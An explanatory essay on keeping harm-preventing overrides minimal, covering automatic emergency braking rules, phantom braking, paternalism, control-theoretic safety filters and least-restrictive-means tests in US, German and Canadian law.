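# Designing AI overrides that intervene least while still preventing harm

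## What an override is, and why it should be small

An override is an automated step that replaces, alters or blocks an action someone else chose, in order to prevent harm. That action is usually chosen by a person, but it can come from another controller, such as the program that flies a drone. Automatic braking in cars is the most familiar example, and an AI assistant that withholds part of what a user asked for is another. Engineers, lawyers and doctors each have a version of the rule that such interference should be as small as its purpose allows, but they don't all mean the same thing by "small".

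Advice and warnings are not overrides, because they leave the person's action as it was. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), which sets safety requirements for new vehicles, includes both warnings and overrides. It requires intelligent speed assistance, which signals to drivers that they are over the limit but must leave them free to exceed the speed it prompts. A pedal that pushed back against the driver's foot would be close to an override, but a driver who pressed through it would still get the speed he wanted. The regulation also requires passenger cars to have emergency braking, which detects a potential collision and slows the car. This is an override because the car no longer does what the driver chose.

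Car regulations also use the word for a person overruling a machine. The EU requires that drivers be able to "override" emergency braking. Under the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), the technical standard for these systems, the driver can interrupt the braking with any positive action that shows awareness of the emergency, such as flooring the accelerator or operating the indicator. This power is a check on the machine's override and also makes it smaller, because automatic braking takes less control from a driver who can cancel it.

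### A car that brakes for its driver

Suppose a driver in town glances at a passenger just as the car in front stops. The nominal action is what the person or controller would do without the override, which here is to carry on at 50 km/h for another second or two. The harm to prevent is a collision.

Under the UN regulation, the car first warns the driver. If the system can predict a collision with another car early enough, the warning must come at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking. If the driver does not respond, the system commands a deceleration of at least 5 metres per second squared, which slows the car by about 18 km/h every second. It may stop braking once the danger has passed.

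An override can correct a driver in many ways. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes a system that warns the driver, brakes when the driver has not, and adds force when the driver has braked too gently. Adding force is the milder of the two braking interventions, since the driver has already decided to brake and the car only brakes harder. Corrections can also differ in when they start, how long they last, and whether they prevent the crash or only make it less severe.

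The regulator, NHTSA, wanted cars to avoid all contact in its tests, while many manufacturers asked for full avoidance at low speeds and only a slower impact at high ones. They argued that a no-contact rule would make the system intervene earlier, when it is less certain that a crash is coming and the driver might still steer around the obstacle. NHTSA answered that steering away succeeds only in very limited circumstances, because it requires an adjacent lane with room in it and a driver able to manage the manoeuvre at speed. That seems a fair reply, but the agency's answer on needless braking was weaker, as it mostly said that it expected manufacturers to solve the problem. Its track tests showed that at least one 2023 model could meet all the pedestrian requirements, but a car can meet those and still brake now and then on an empty road.

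The case for sometimes overriding drivers is strong. NHTSA estimated that its rule, FMVSS 127, would save at least 362 lives a year and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries. Most vehicles must comply by September 2029, but *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes car makers as uncertain whether the rule will take effect, and in what form.

### Two reasons for restraint

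Even if emergency braking saves lives, one reason not to have it brake earlier, harder and more often is that the driver has a claim to decide. Drivers choose where to go, how to get there and, within the law, how much risk to take on the way. A correction displaces some of that choice even when it is right. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety with Agency* that abrupt interventions that ignore what the driver is doing also risk weakening the driver's sense of control.

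The other reason is that the machine may be wrong. In 2024 NHTSA reported 1,294 consumer complaints that Honda CR-V and Accord cars had braked without cause. After adding manufacturers' reports and removing duplicates, it listed 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related to the alleged defect. The Connexion's *Drivers in France bring legal case over 'phantom braking'* describes a complaint by eleven motorists, one of whom says her car was travelling at about 100 km/h on a motorway when it stopped abruptly and veered towards the safety barrier. Manufacturers dispute that there is a problem. The French vehicle surveillance service has opened an inquiry and is collecting more cases through the Ministère de la Transition écologique's form, *Signalements freinages intempestifs*.

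Complaints are not confirmed faults. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the American regulator, NHTSA, closed that case because it had found little demonstrated hazard to drivers. So it is hard to say how often false braking happens, or how often it hurts anyone. It is clearer that larger corrections do more harm when they are mistaken. A mistaken warning startles the driver, but a mistaken emergency stop in fast traffic can cause the kind of crash the system exists to prevent. NHTSA gives this as its reason for testing false activation. It runs two such tests, one with a steel plate lying in the road and one with a clear lane between two stationary cars, and concedes that they are far from comprehensive.

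A system can also detect road conditions correctly and still intervene when it shouldn't. Police sometimes hit a suspect's vehicle deliberately to disable it, so NHTSA allows an on-off control for emergency braking in police vehicles, but forbids a dedicated off switch in ordinary ones. It also expects manufacturers to disable the braking automatically when it would misfire, for instance when a snowplough blocks the sensors.

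Overrides that go wrong too often may also lose their safety benefit. One of the French complainants told The Connexion that she now turns emergency braking off every time she uses the car. The UN regulation says false braking should not become so common that drivers are tempted to switch the system off. The European Union lets drivers do so, but only by a series of deliberate steps, and the system comes back on the next time the car starts. NHTSA decided that an off switch would sacrifice too many of the lives the rule was meant to save. Both policies are defensible, but the American one depends more on the system being right, because a driver whose car brakes falsely has fewer ways to override it.

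Better sensors weaken only one of the two reasons for keeping overrides small, the worry about error. A system that was nearly always right could reasonably intervene more readily than today's systems do. The owner's claim to decide would remain, because even a perfectly accurate machine would be taking something from its owner if it made every risky choice for them.

### Harm to others and harm to oneself

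A person's claim to decide is stronger or weaker depending on who would get hurt. A driver, for example, has no claim to decide whether a pedestrian gets hit. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher, held that society may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. *Mill versus Paternalism* quotes, as typical of his view, his statement that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant" for using that power.

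The first reason for restraint is therefore much weaker when a car brakes for a pedestrian, though the driver can still ask that the car take no more control than it needs. The second reason is just as strong, because a false alarm is just as bad when it concerns someone else's safety.

Overriding people for their own good is paternalism. Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, defines it as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and only because one believes this will make them better off. The definition in *Internal and External Paternalism* is a little wider and includes interference with how someone makes decisions, as well as with what they do.

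Paternalism needs more justification than protecting others does. If the only person at risk is the one choosing, the choice wrongs nobody else. People also tend to know better than an outsider what they want from their lives and what they would risk for it. And being overruled about one's own life is a loss in itself, even when things turn out well. Byskov (2019), in *Qualitative and quantitative interpretations of the least restrictive means*, attributes the last two reasons to Mill. Mill also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere with an adult of sound mind, but on whoever objects to interfering with a child.

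Mill illustrates the limits with someone about to step onto a damaged bridge, where a bystander sees the danger but does not speak the same language. A soft paternalist, in Dworkin's terms, would hold the walker back by force only until he finds out whether the walker knows about the damage. If the walker knows and still wants to cross, the bystander must let go. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to hold him back anyway.

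Emergency braking under the UN regulation looks a lot like the soft version. The system brakes on the assumption that the driver has not noticed the stopped car, and it gives way if he shows that he has. The drafters also told manufacturers to avoid automatic braking where the driver would not recognise an impending collision. A car that kept braking for the driver's own sake, after he had plainly seen the danger and chosen to press on, would be an example of the hard version.

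Few real overrides are purely paternalist or purely for the protection of others. When a car brakes automatically, it protects its driver and passengers as well as the people in the car ahead, and Dworkin notes that mixed motives make his third condition difficult to apply. One workable check is to ask whether the intervention would still be justified if the overridden person's own good were ignored. Braking for a pedestrian or an occupied car passes easily. Refusing to move until a lone driver fastens his seat belt is much harder to justify this way, and its defenders would have to argue openly for it on paternalist grounds.

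### Two rules and what they leave open

Engineers build restraint into safety filters, which are programs that check each proposed action and change it if it would lead to harm. Oh and colleagues, who built one for drivers in a racing simulator, contrast two designs. A last-resort filter does nothing until the car reaches the edge of the safe set, the situations from which some course of action can still avoid harm forever, and then it takes over completely. Engineers call this design "least restrictive" because it leaves the driver alone for as long as possible. A minimal-deviation filter may step in sooner, but it applies the permitted action closest to the driver's own. In a study with 83 participants, it left drivers with a greater sense of agency than the last-resort filter did.

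Lawyers and medical ethicists use the rule of the least restrictive means, under which a restriction is justified only if no less restrictive one would achieve its purpose. Byskov gives the example of vaccination, where a voluntary programme is preferable to a mandatory one as long as it does not make the disease more likely to spread. A gentler measure that works less well is therefore not automatically preferable. Under a further test, proportionality in the strict sense, the benefit of a restriction must outweigh the burden it imposes. Isolating someone for days over a common cold might be the only sure way to stop them passing it on, but it would usually be out of proportion to such a mild illness.

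Neither rule specifies how to measure "least." Intrusiveness is how much an override takes from the person subjected to it, which can be measured in several ways. Half a second of hard braking changes the driver's action a lot but only briefly, while a gentle speed cap changes it little at any moment but lasts the whole journey. Which override is smaller depends on the measure, and so does the choice between the two filter designs. Byskov raises a similar question in public health about whether to count the options an intervention removes or consider how valuable they were.

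An override that intervenes as little as possible can fail if its estimates are wrong. For example, a brake that takes off just enough speed to miss the car in front has no margin if the road is wetter than estimated. The designer has to decide how much extra intrusion to accept to guard against such errors, because the goal of intervening least doesn't specify an amount.

The hardest of the three questions is what an AI assistant should do with a user's request. The assistant can refuse, give a partial answer that includes only the safe part, or steer the user towards something else. A car's sensors can measure the distance to an obstacle, but an assistant asked how much of a medicine is dangerous often cannot tell whether the user is a nurse, a worried parent or someone thinking of taking that much. It may therefore not know whom it would be protecting, or whether there is any harm to prevent.

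## Two engineering meanings of intervening least

Engineers can state their version of the rule exactly, because positions and speeds are numbers and the laws of motion determine what happens next. But they use "least" to mean either leaving the driver alone for as long as possible or changing the driver's action as little as possible. A filter can do very well at the first and badly at the second.

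The filter has the same three parts under both meanings. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) identify these parts across a wide range of robotics designs in *The Safety Filter*. A monitor checks each proposed action. A fallback policy is a plan for avoiding harm from some point on, such as braking to a stop and staying stopped. An intervention rule determines what happens to an action that fails the check.

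The filter allows an action only if the fallback policy would still work afterward. Take a robot crossing a room it has not fully mapped, with braking as its fallback policy. The filter allows any move from which the robot could still stop inside the mapped area. The robot can therefore always avoid a collision by braking, though it may never need to. Hsu and colleagues prove this for filters in general, provided that the fallback policy works from the starting point and that the model of the vehicle and its surroundings is correct.

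The quality of the fallback policy therefore affects how often the filter has to intervene. If a car's fallback policy can only brake, the filter must intervene earlier than if the policy can also steer around an obstacle. Designers can make the override less intrusive by improving the fallback policy, without changing the rule for when to intervene.

### Where harm is still avoidable

A filter that blocked only actions that cause an immediate collision would intervene too late. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not hit anything but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

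The safe set leaves such situations out. No situation in it is itself a failure, and from every situation in it some course of action keeps the vehicle inside the set forever. Many sets meet these two conditions, including some useless ones. For example, Hsu and colleagues discuss a robot that can stay safe by never moving from a clear spot. The largest such set, called the maximal safe set, matters for restraint because it contains every situation from which harm is avoidable. If a designer builds a filter around a smaller set, people lose options that were never dangerous.

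Engineers find the maximal safe set with a safety value function, written V. They start from a margin, usually the distance to the nearest thing the vehicle must not hit, which turns negative once it has hit it. Each possible course of action has a worst moment, when the margin is smallest. V is the margin at the worst moment of the best course of action:

V(situation) = the maximum, over all courses of action, of the smallest margin at any future time.

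If V is zero or more, some course of action avoids harm for ever. If V is negative, none does.

Suppose the car from the previous section is travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary car and can brake at 5 metres per second squared but cannot steer away. Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, or about 19 metres, and V is the gap minus that distance. At 30 metres V is about 11, so a driver who braked at once would stop with 11 metres to spare. At 15 metres V is about −4, so a crash is certain even though the cars have not yet touched. If the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, the edge of the safe set would move from 19 metres to 12, and the driver could go seven metres further before any filter needed to act.

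Most vehicles are too complicated for a formula like this. Engineers instead divide time into steps, so that V now is the smaller of the present margin and the best V the vehicle can reach at the next step. A computer can apply this rule repeatedly over a grid of possible situations until the values stop changing. The computation grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, computed V for a simulated car with five variables (two for position, plus heading, speed and turning rate). The safe part of their race track shrinks inward from the edges as the car goes faster. For bigger systems, engineers train neural networks to approximate V, but the approximation comes with no guarantee unless someone verifies it separately.

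### Leaving the driver alone for as long as possible

The last-resort filter takes over when V falls to zero and applies the action that steers hardest away from harm.

The name "least restrictive" is accurate in one sense. Any filter that guarantees safety must stop a driver who is about to leave the maximal safe set, because outside that set nobody can prevent the harm. A last-resort filter intervenes only then. Hsu and colleagues describe the ideal case as a "perfect" filter, which allows every action that keeps the vehicle in the maximal safe set. They show that such a filter reduces the vehicle's performance no more than safety requires, even if its designer doesn't know where the driver wants to go.

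But the definition of a perfect filter specifies only which actions must pass. It allows any safe replacement for the others, including one that changes the action much more than necessary. The last-resort filter's usual replacement doesn't depend on what the driver wanted. The filter can also cause chatter, which is rapid switching of control between the filter and the driver. If a driver keeps pushing towards the edge, the filter takes over, moves the vehicle slightly inward and hands control back, and the driver pushes towards the edge again.

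The same idea of restraint is older than safety filters. In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed supervisory control, a theory for systems that change through separate events rather than smooth motion. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* mentions computer operating systems as one example. The supervisor watches events and can forbid some but not others. In the original theory, it cannot make any event happen.

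Suppose a workshop machine drops each finished part into a tray that holds one. The supervisor can forbid the machine to start a part but can't stop it from finishing one. To prevent an overflow, the supervisor has to forbid starting whenever the tray is full, even though starting a part doesn't itself cause an overflow. It allows every other start. This is the same idea as the safe set, applied to a system whose states have no distances between them.

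Ramadge and Wonham wanted the supervisor that forbids as little as possible, which they call maximally permissive. They take a set of acceptable event sequences and look for the largest part of it that a supervisor can enforce, meaning that no unstoppable event ever leads out of that part. A largest part exists because combining enforceable parts always gives another enforceable part, so combining all of them gives one that contains every other. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) proves the same for supervisors that can also make events happen. *On the supremal controllable sublanguage of a given language* (Wonham and Ramadge, 1984) shows how to compute this largest part for finite-state systems, by starting with the full set and repeating one operation until nothing changes. Infinite systems can be harder. *More on Maximally Permissive Similarity Control of Discrete Event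 Systems* (2024) points out that an established method for a related problem can fail when one event has infinitely many possible results.

An advantage of this sense of "least" is that nobody has to decide how bad each prohibition is, or whether one large restriction is worse than three small ones. One supervisor is more permissive than another if it allows everything the other allows and something more. For the same reason, the comparison leaves out what people care about, so a forbidden event counts the same whether it was the only one the operator wanted or one the operator would never have chosen.

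Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, adopted the idea and called it shielding. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield in advance from a safety rule and a simplified model of the program's surroundings. The rule can be simple, such as keeping a water tank above one litre, or it can involve time, such as keeping a valve open for at least three seconds once it opens. The shield has to plan ahead, so if a car is heading for a cliff, it must slow the car long before the edge, when nothing abnormal has happened yet.

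Alshiekh and colleagues require "minimum interference", meaning that the shield forbids an action only if it could endanger safety. The shield can sit before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions to pick from, or after the learner, where it lets safe choices through and replaces unsafe ones. Both count as minimum interference, but they would feel quite different to a person, who would still make the choice when given a list but would have an unsafe choice replaced by the machine's.

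Papers also differ slightly on the condition for intervening. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as intervening if and only if the system will surely break the rule otherwise, a stricter test than whether it could break the rule. The two tests are equivalent when the model predicts the future exactly. When it doesn't, a shield that acts on possible harm may intervene far more often. These papers all assess restraint by when the filter acts. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), for instance, compares three current designs by the set of situations in which each stays inactive.

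### Changing the driver's action as little as possible

The minimal-deviation filter keeps its correction as small as a safety condition allows at every moment. Krstic (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters*, credits the filter's modern form to 2014 work by Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, who applied it to adaptive cruise control.

The safety condition comes from a control barrier function, written h. This is a function of the vehicle's situation that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge, so it works as a measure of remaining margin. The condition limits how fast the margin may shrink:

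rate of change of h ≥ −α(h).

The tuning parameter, α, can be any function that is zero when h is zero and rises as h rises. The rest of this section uses the simplest choice, which is to multiply h by a constant, also written α. With α at 0.5 per second, a vehicle with 10 metres of margin may use it up at no more than 5 metres per second, and a vehicle with 2 metres left at no more than 1 metre per second. At the edge of the safe set the permitted rate is zero, so the vehicle cannot cross it. For h to count as a control barrier function, every state in the safe set must have at least one available action that meets the condition.

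The filter then solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise (applied action − nominal action)², subject to the condition on h.

If the nominal action already meets the condition, the smallest possible distance is zero and the filter changes nothing. Otherwise, the filter adds a push in the direction that raises h most directly, just large enough to meet the condition exactly. Matias and Silvestre (2026) give a formula for this in *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions*. The formula assumes that the vehicle can push that hard, so limits on engines and brakes make the design more difficult.

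Finding a suitable h is the hard part. Wang and colleagues note that no universal method exists, and the functions engineers find often describe a safe set smaller than the maximal one. A minimal-deviation filter may then restrict the driver in two ways, by ruling out harmless situations and by slowing the driver on the way to them. The first restriction is avoidable in principle, because the value function V is itself a valid barrier function when it is smooth enough. Oh and colleagues built their racing filter on a learned version of V for this reason.

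### A vehicle approaching a wall

An example with one variable makes the difference plain. A vehicle drives straight towards a wall, forwards only. Its speed u is commanded directly, so it can change speed instantly, and its distance to the wall is d. The margin h is simply d, which shrinks at u metres per second. The barrier condition therefore becomes:

u ≤ αd.

Suppose α is 0.5 per second and a driver asks for 3 m/s throughout. More than 6 metres from the wall, the limit is above 3 m/s and the driver gets the speed he asks for. Closer than that, the filter slows him down. At 4 metres it allows 2 m/s, which is 1 m/s less than he asks for, and at 2 metres it allows 1 m/s.

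The last-resort filter, by contrast, lets the driver keep the full 3 m/s until he reaches the wall, where it cuts his speed to zero. This vehicle can stop instantly, so every position short of the wall is safe and V is just d.

| Distance to wall | Minimal-deviation filter, α = 0.5 | Minimal-deviation filter, α = 1 | Last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 3 m/s | 3 m/s | 3 m/s |
| 6 m | 3 m/s | 3 m/s | 3 m/s |
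| 4 m | 2 m/s | 3 m/s | 3 m/s |
| 2 m | 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.5 m/s | 1 m/s | 3 m/s |
| At the wall | 0 m/s | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

The minimal-deviation filter corrects earlier and more gently than the last-resort filter, which waits and then takes over completely. From the 6-metre mark, the last-resort vehicle reaches the wall in 2 seconds. At that point the minimal-deviation vehicle is still 2.2 metres away, moving at 1.1 m/s. It keeps slowing as it gets closer and in theory never touches the wall. A real car can't stop instantly. At 3 m/s, with the brakes assumed earlier, it would need 0.9 metres to stop, so a real last-resort filter would brake hard from that distance.

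Which filter takes less over the whole approach depends on how one adds up the corrections. Summing the speed lost over time gives the distance the driver asked for minus the distance he covered. This total is always smaller for the last-resort filter, because its vehicle is never behind. If one first squares each correction, as the minimal-deviation filter does at each instant, large cuts count for much more than small ones. The minimal-deviation filter's total then becomes the smaller one about 2.6 seconds after the 6-metre mark, assuming the driver keeps asking for 3 m/s.

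The minimal-deviation filter performs worst when a driver was never going to hit the wall. Suppose he plans to approach at 3 m/s and stop 1 metre short. The last-resort filter never intervenes. The minimal-deviation filter starts slowing him 6 metres from the wall, so his last 5 metres take 3.6 seconds instead of 1.7. Each correction is the smallest that meets the filter's condition, but the condition is stricter than his safety requires.

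The last-resort filter, in turn, can override the driver more than necessary when it does act. If this vehicle could reverse, the filter would send it backwards at full speed instead of stopping it, because that action steers hardest away from the wall. A designer can avoid this by combining the two ideas, waiting until the vehicle reaches the safety boundary and then applying the closest safe action. Krstic describes a method from the 1980s that works this way, although it adjusts estimates rather than steering vehicles. It leaves each adjustment alone until the estimate reaches the boundary, then lets the estimate slide along it.

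### Smallest now, or smallest over time

Krstic uses essentially the same example, with α equal to 1, to show a limit of the minimal-deviation filter. Krstic calls the filter "myopic" because it picks the smallest correction at each instant without accounting for what follows. In settings more complex than a straight line, a series of these corrections can leave a vehicle stuck behind an obstacle it could have driven around.

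Krstic finds that doubling a filter's correction is enough to make it optimal over all future time, given a cost that penalises both loss of safety and departure from the nominal action. In the wall example with α at 0.5, the doubled filter would allow 1 m/s instead of 2 m/s at 4 metres, and the vehicle would settle 3 metres from the wall. This result depends on a cost that rewards extra distance from danger, so it doesn't show that the ordinary filter intervenes too little. A driver who wants to park near the wall would reasonably reject that cost. But the result does show that we need to specify whether "smallest correction" means smallest at the current moment or over the whole journey.

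### Choosing alpha

The minimal-deviation filter starts correcting later as α increases. It starts 30 metres from the wall when α is 0.1, 3 metres when α is 1, and 10 centimetres when α is 30, at which point it is nearly a last-resort filter. So the two filters are as much the ends of a range as they are rival designs, at least when they use the same safe set.

*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents this range to industrial users as a single setting, s, between 0 and 1. At each time step, the vehicle or machine may use up at most a share s of its remaining margin. When s is 1, the filter only prevents it from crossing the edge. As s approaches 0, the filter steps in earlier and more smoothly, which the researchers recommend for equipment that responds slowly or has noisy sensors. When they ran the filter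 on an electric motor, each calculation took at most 28 millionths of a second, within the limit of 150.

In practice α affects safety as well as comfort and speed, although in theory every positive α is safe. Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated racing car, using a filter designed for a simpler model of the car and a second controller to make the full car follow that model. With α at 1, the car finished all 100 trials without a collision and passed an average of 120.8 gates, their measure of distance covered. With α at 2, it passed 125.5 gates but had collisions in two trials, probably because a higher α lets the simple model approach the edge faster than the real car can follow. Two trials with collisions out of 100 are weak evidence for an exact trade-off, but the direction matches the theory of such simplified models. Adding a small safety buffer to the filter at α = 2 eliminated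 the collisions and still allowed 124.9 gates, so the buffer sacrificed less distance than lowering α to 1.

The same tests also give a reason not to judge restraint by the size of the safe set alone. On a simpler track, Wang and colleagues ran the minimal-deviation filter with the exact maximal safe set and, separately, with a learned barrier function that wrongly classed many safe situations as unsafe. Neither car collided, but the one using the exact set passed about 80 gates and the one using the learned function passed about 90. One plausible explanation is that this filter responds to how the margin changes well inside the set, so a function that places the edge correctly can still slow the car too much as it approaches.

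Some users will not accept any early correction. Schneeberger, Mastellone and Dörfler (2024), in *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions*, report that industrial firms often avoid minimal-deviation filters because they might alter a controller that engineers have spent years tuning and, in some cases, certifying. Schneeberger and colleagues also object that the usual definition of a safety filter doesn't specify how far it may change the original controller's behaviour. Their own filter, which they demonstrated on a simulated power converter, provably does nothing within a defined region of normal operation and makes smooth corrections only between that region and the edge of the safe set. For a driver, the equivalent would be a guarantee that the car will never interfere with ordinary driving and will correct gently beyond it, though someone would still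 have to decide where ordinary driving ends.

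## The least restrictive means test in law

Judges who apply the least restrictive means test have a harder comparison to make than designers of safety filters, who can calculate how much each possible correction would slow a car. A judge has to compare an actual law with one that nobody has passed, often with little evidence of how well either would work.

The full test has four steps, and a law that limits someone's rights must pass them all:

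1. Legitimate aim: the state is pursuing something it is entitled to pursue.
2. Suitability: the restriction helps to achieve that aim.
3. Necessity: no less restrictive means would achieve the aim as well.
4. Proportionality in the strict sense: the benefit of the restriction outweighs what it costs.

Necessity is the least restrictive means test itself. A law fails it if there is an available alternative that meets both of these conditions:

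restriction(alternative) < restriction(law)

effectiveness(alternative) ≥ effectiveness(law)

Because of the second condition, a law does not fail this step just because a gentler but less effective measure exists, though the law must still pass the final weighing. *Less Restrictive Alternatives in Antitrust Law* calls an alternative that meets both conditions "dominant" and observes that most alternatives in competition law are less effective and therefore not dominant.

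Spece (1988), in *The Most Effective or Least Restrictive Alternative*, derives the test from the principle that government should not inflict needless harm. He thinks the same principle also requires the state to achieve more of its aim whenever it can do so without further burdening anyone's rights, though this consequence is less familiar.

A court also has to know which of two laws is more restrictive. Coenen (2017), in *More Restrictive Alternatives*, proposes that one law is more restrictive than another if it treats at least one regulated person worse and none better. Ramadge and Wonham compare their supervisors in much the same way, and both definitions leave some pairs unranked. Coenen's cannot rank a law that fines a thousand people lightly against a law that jails ten, though a court may have to choose between them.

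### What Arkansas asked its teachers

In 1958 Arkansas began requiring every teacher in a state-supported school or college to submit a sworn list each year of every organisation they had belonged to or regularly given money to in the past five years. B. T. Shelton had taught in Little Rock for 25 years and belonged to the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. He refused to submit a list, and the school district did not renew his contract. Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *Shelton v. Tucker* describes the law as overtly segregationist and meant to rid the schools of teachers who belonged to groups like the NAACP.

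In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Shelton v. Tucker* (1960), five of the nine justices struck down the law without relying on that motive. They accepted that a state may investigate whether its teachers are competent and fit, but found that the law made teachers disclose far more than that aim required, including their churches, political parties and social clubs. The majority mentioned that Arkansas could have asked certain teachers about all their organisations, all teachers about certain organisations, or how much time each teacher spent on such activities.

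The harm to teachers was easy to see, because they worked on one-year contracts and a school board could drop them without a hearing or a reason. The law did not require boards to keep the lists confidential. One witness testified that his group, the Capital Citizens Council, intended to get some of the lists and remove teachers who supported organisations it disliked, such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the Urban League.

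The dissenters objected that the majority never showed its narrower questions would have worked as well. Justice Felix Frankfurter argued that a teacher's estimate of hours is harder to check than a list of names, and that the list also told the school whom it could ask about the teacher. Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed that narrower questions would show more respect for privacy, but he did not see how a school could know in advance which memberships would matter. Both would have upheld the law and dealt with any abuse when it happened. Waiting for abuse seems a weak safeguard, because a teacher who lost his job without learning why would have had trouble proving it.

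### Filters or prison terms

In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court made the comparison of effectiveness explicit. Congress had passed the Child Online Protection Act, under which commercial publishers faced a $50,000 fine and six months in prison for knowingly posting sexual material "harmful to minors" on the web. Publishers who checked visitors' ages, for example by asking for a credit card, could raise this as a defence, but prosecutors could still charge them.

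Five justices upheld an order blocking the law, mainly because parents could use filtering software instead. Filters restrict less because they work at the receiving end. Adults without children can see what they like without identifying themselves, parents can switch the filter off, and no publisher risks prison.

The majority thought filters might also work better. One witness had estimated that 40% of the material came from overseas, where the American law would not stop it. A commission set up by Congress scored server filters at 7.4 for effectiveness and home computer filters at 6.5, compared with 5.9 for adult identity checks and 5.5 for credit cards. These scores supported the majority, though they did not measure how many children each method protects.

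Nobody had given the trial court figures on how often filters blocked harmless pages or missed harmful ones. The government had the burden of proof, so it lost because of that gap. Once the challengers proposed filters, the government had to show that filters were less effective than the law. Showing that filters had flaws was not enough, and the challengers did not have to show that filters were better.

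Spece also puts the burden on the state, because the state usually has much better access to data about the alternatives. The same argument applies to car makers, because a manufacturer can test whether adding force to the driver's own braking would prevent as many crashes as taking over, while a driver who objects to the takeover cannot.

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the majority was wrong to treat filters as an alternative to the law, because families already had them when Congress acted and children were still seeing the material. Relying on filters, he argued, meant doing nothing, which is always less restrictive than passing a law. He would have asked whether filters and age checks together protected children significantly better than filters alone. He thought they did, because filters could not screen images without telltale words, cost a family about $40, and did not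 protect a child at a friend's house.

The majority replied that Congress could do more to encourage filters, and that almost any restriction would pass the test if it only had to add something to existing protections. Breyer's comparison is more realistic because a family can use both methods at once. It needs a further limit, which he supplied by also counting the burden on adults, which he thought was modest.

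### The milder law that someone can always imagine

Breyer also objected that the test could invalidate almost any law. He quoted Justice Harry Blackmun, who had written in 1979 that a judge would have to be "unimaginative indeed" not to think of something a little less drastic. Congress could, for instance, give every parent a free computer with a filter installed and pay federal employees to teach them to use it. Breyer argued that the Constitution cannot require the government to disprove that such "magic solutions" exist.

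The test has some defences against this. The majority in *Ashcroft* limited the comparison to "available, effective alternatives", and Spece's version does not require the state to use an alternative that costs more or works less well. Most slightly milder laws are also slightly less effective. For example, if Arkansas had asked about four years of memberships instead of five, it would have intruded slightly less but also learned slightly less.

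But the result then depends on how finely the court measures effectiveness. If it counts even a small loss of information, it will find that four years is less effective than five, and almost every law will survive. Few laws will survive if it treats four years as good enough, because it can then say the same about three, and then about two.

The result also depends on how the court describes the aim. Harlan assumed that Arkansas wanted to know everything that might bear on a teacher's fitness, and no narrower question would have achieved that. Several narrower questions might have been enough if the state only wanted to identify unfit teachers. NHTSA and the car makers likewise disagreed about the aim of emergency braking when they argued over whether it must avoid all contact at high speed. So whoever defines the aim of an override also decides much of what counts as the least restrictive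 way to achieve it.

### Germany and Canada

Coenen notes that courts in other countries treat the search for a less restrictive means as a separate part of proportionality review. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applies the four steps almost exactly as listed above. Under its necessity test, a measure fails if the legislature could have chosen an equally effective one that restricted the right less. In 1980, for example, the court considered a ban on selling puffed-rice sweets that shoppers might mistake for chocolate. It held that the ban went too far because a clear label would have protected shoppers.

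German judges give the legislature considerable room to judge what will work, and they require any proposed alternative to be clearly as effective. This answers much of Breyer's worry, since a merely imaginable alternative does not defeat a law. However, they may uphold a restriction because nobody has yet tested the alternative. As a second safeguard, a court can still reject a necessary measure at the final weighing if its burden is too great.

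Canada's Supreme Court set out its version of the test in *R v Oakes* (1986). Police had found David Oakes with eight small vials of hashish oil, and the law presumed that anyone caught with a drug meant to sell it unless he proved otherwise. The court said that a restriction must serve a pressing and substantial aim, be rationally connected to it, and impair the right "as little as possible", a requirement called minimal impairment. The benefits must also be in proportion to the harm, and the government has to prove all of this. The court did not reach minimal impairment in Oakes's case because the law failed the rational connection requirement: possessing a small amount of a drug is not a rational ground for presuming an intention to sell it.

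Later that year, in *R v Edwards Books and Art*, the court loosened the wording of the test. Ontario required most shops to close on Sundays so that their workers would have a common day of rest. The law hurt Jewish and other shopkeepers who already closed on Saturdays for religious reasons. The province exempted only some small shops that had closed on Saturday. It could have exempted every shopkeeper who sincerely kept Saturday as a holy day, but then officials would have had to question people about their faith, and more shop workers would have lost their Sunday off.

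The court upheld the law. It asked whether Ontario had limited religious freedom as little as was "reasonably possible", and said that judges should not replace the legislature's view of exactly where to draw a line with their own. Adding "reasonably" to the *Oakes* wording matters a good deal, because under *Edwards Books* the province only had to choose from a range of reasonable schemes. Under the original wording, the possibility of a slightly larger size limit for exempt shops might have counted against the law.

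### A test without the least restrictive means

American courts vary their deference mainly by choosing among tests. Strict scrutiny requires a law to serve a compelling aim by the least restrictive means. Intermediate scrutiny is looser, and rational-basis review requires only that a law be rationally related to a legitimate interest. The choice of test can decide the case, as it did when the Supreme Court considered age checks again.

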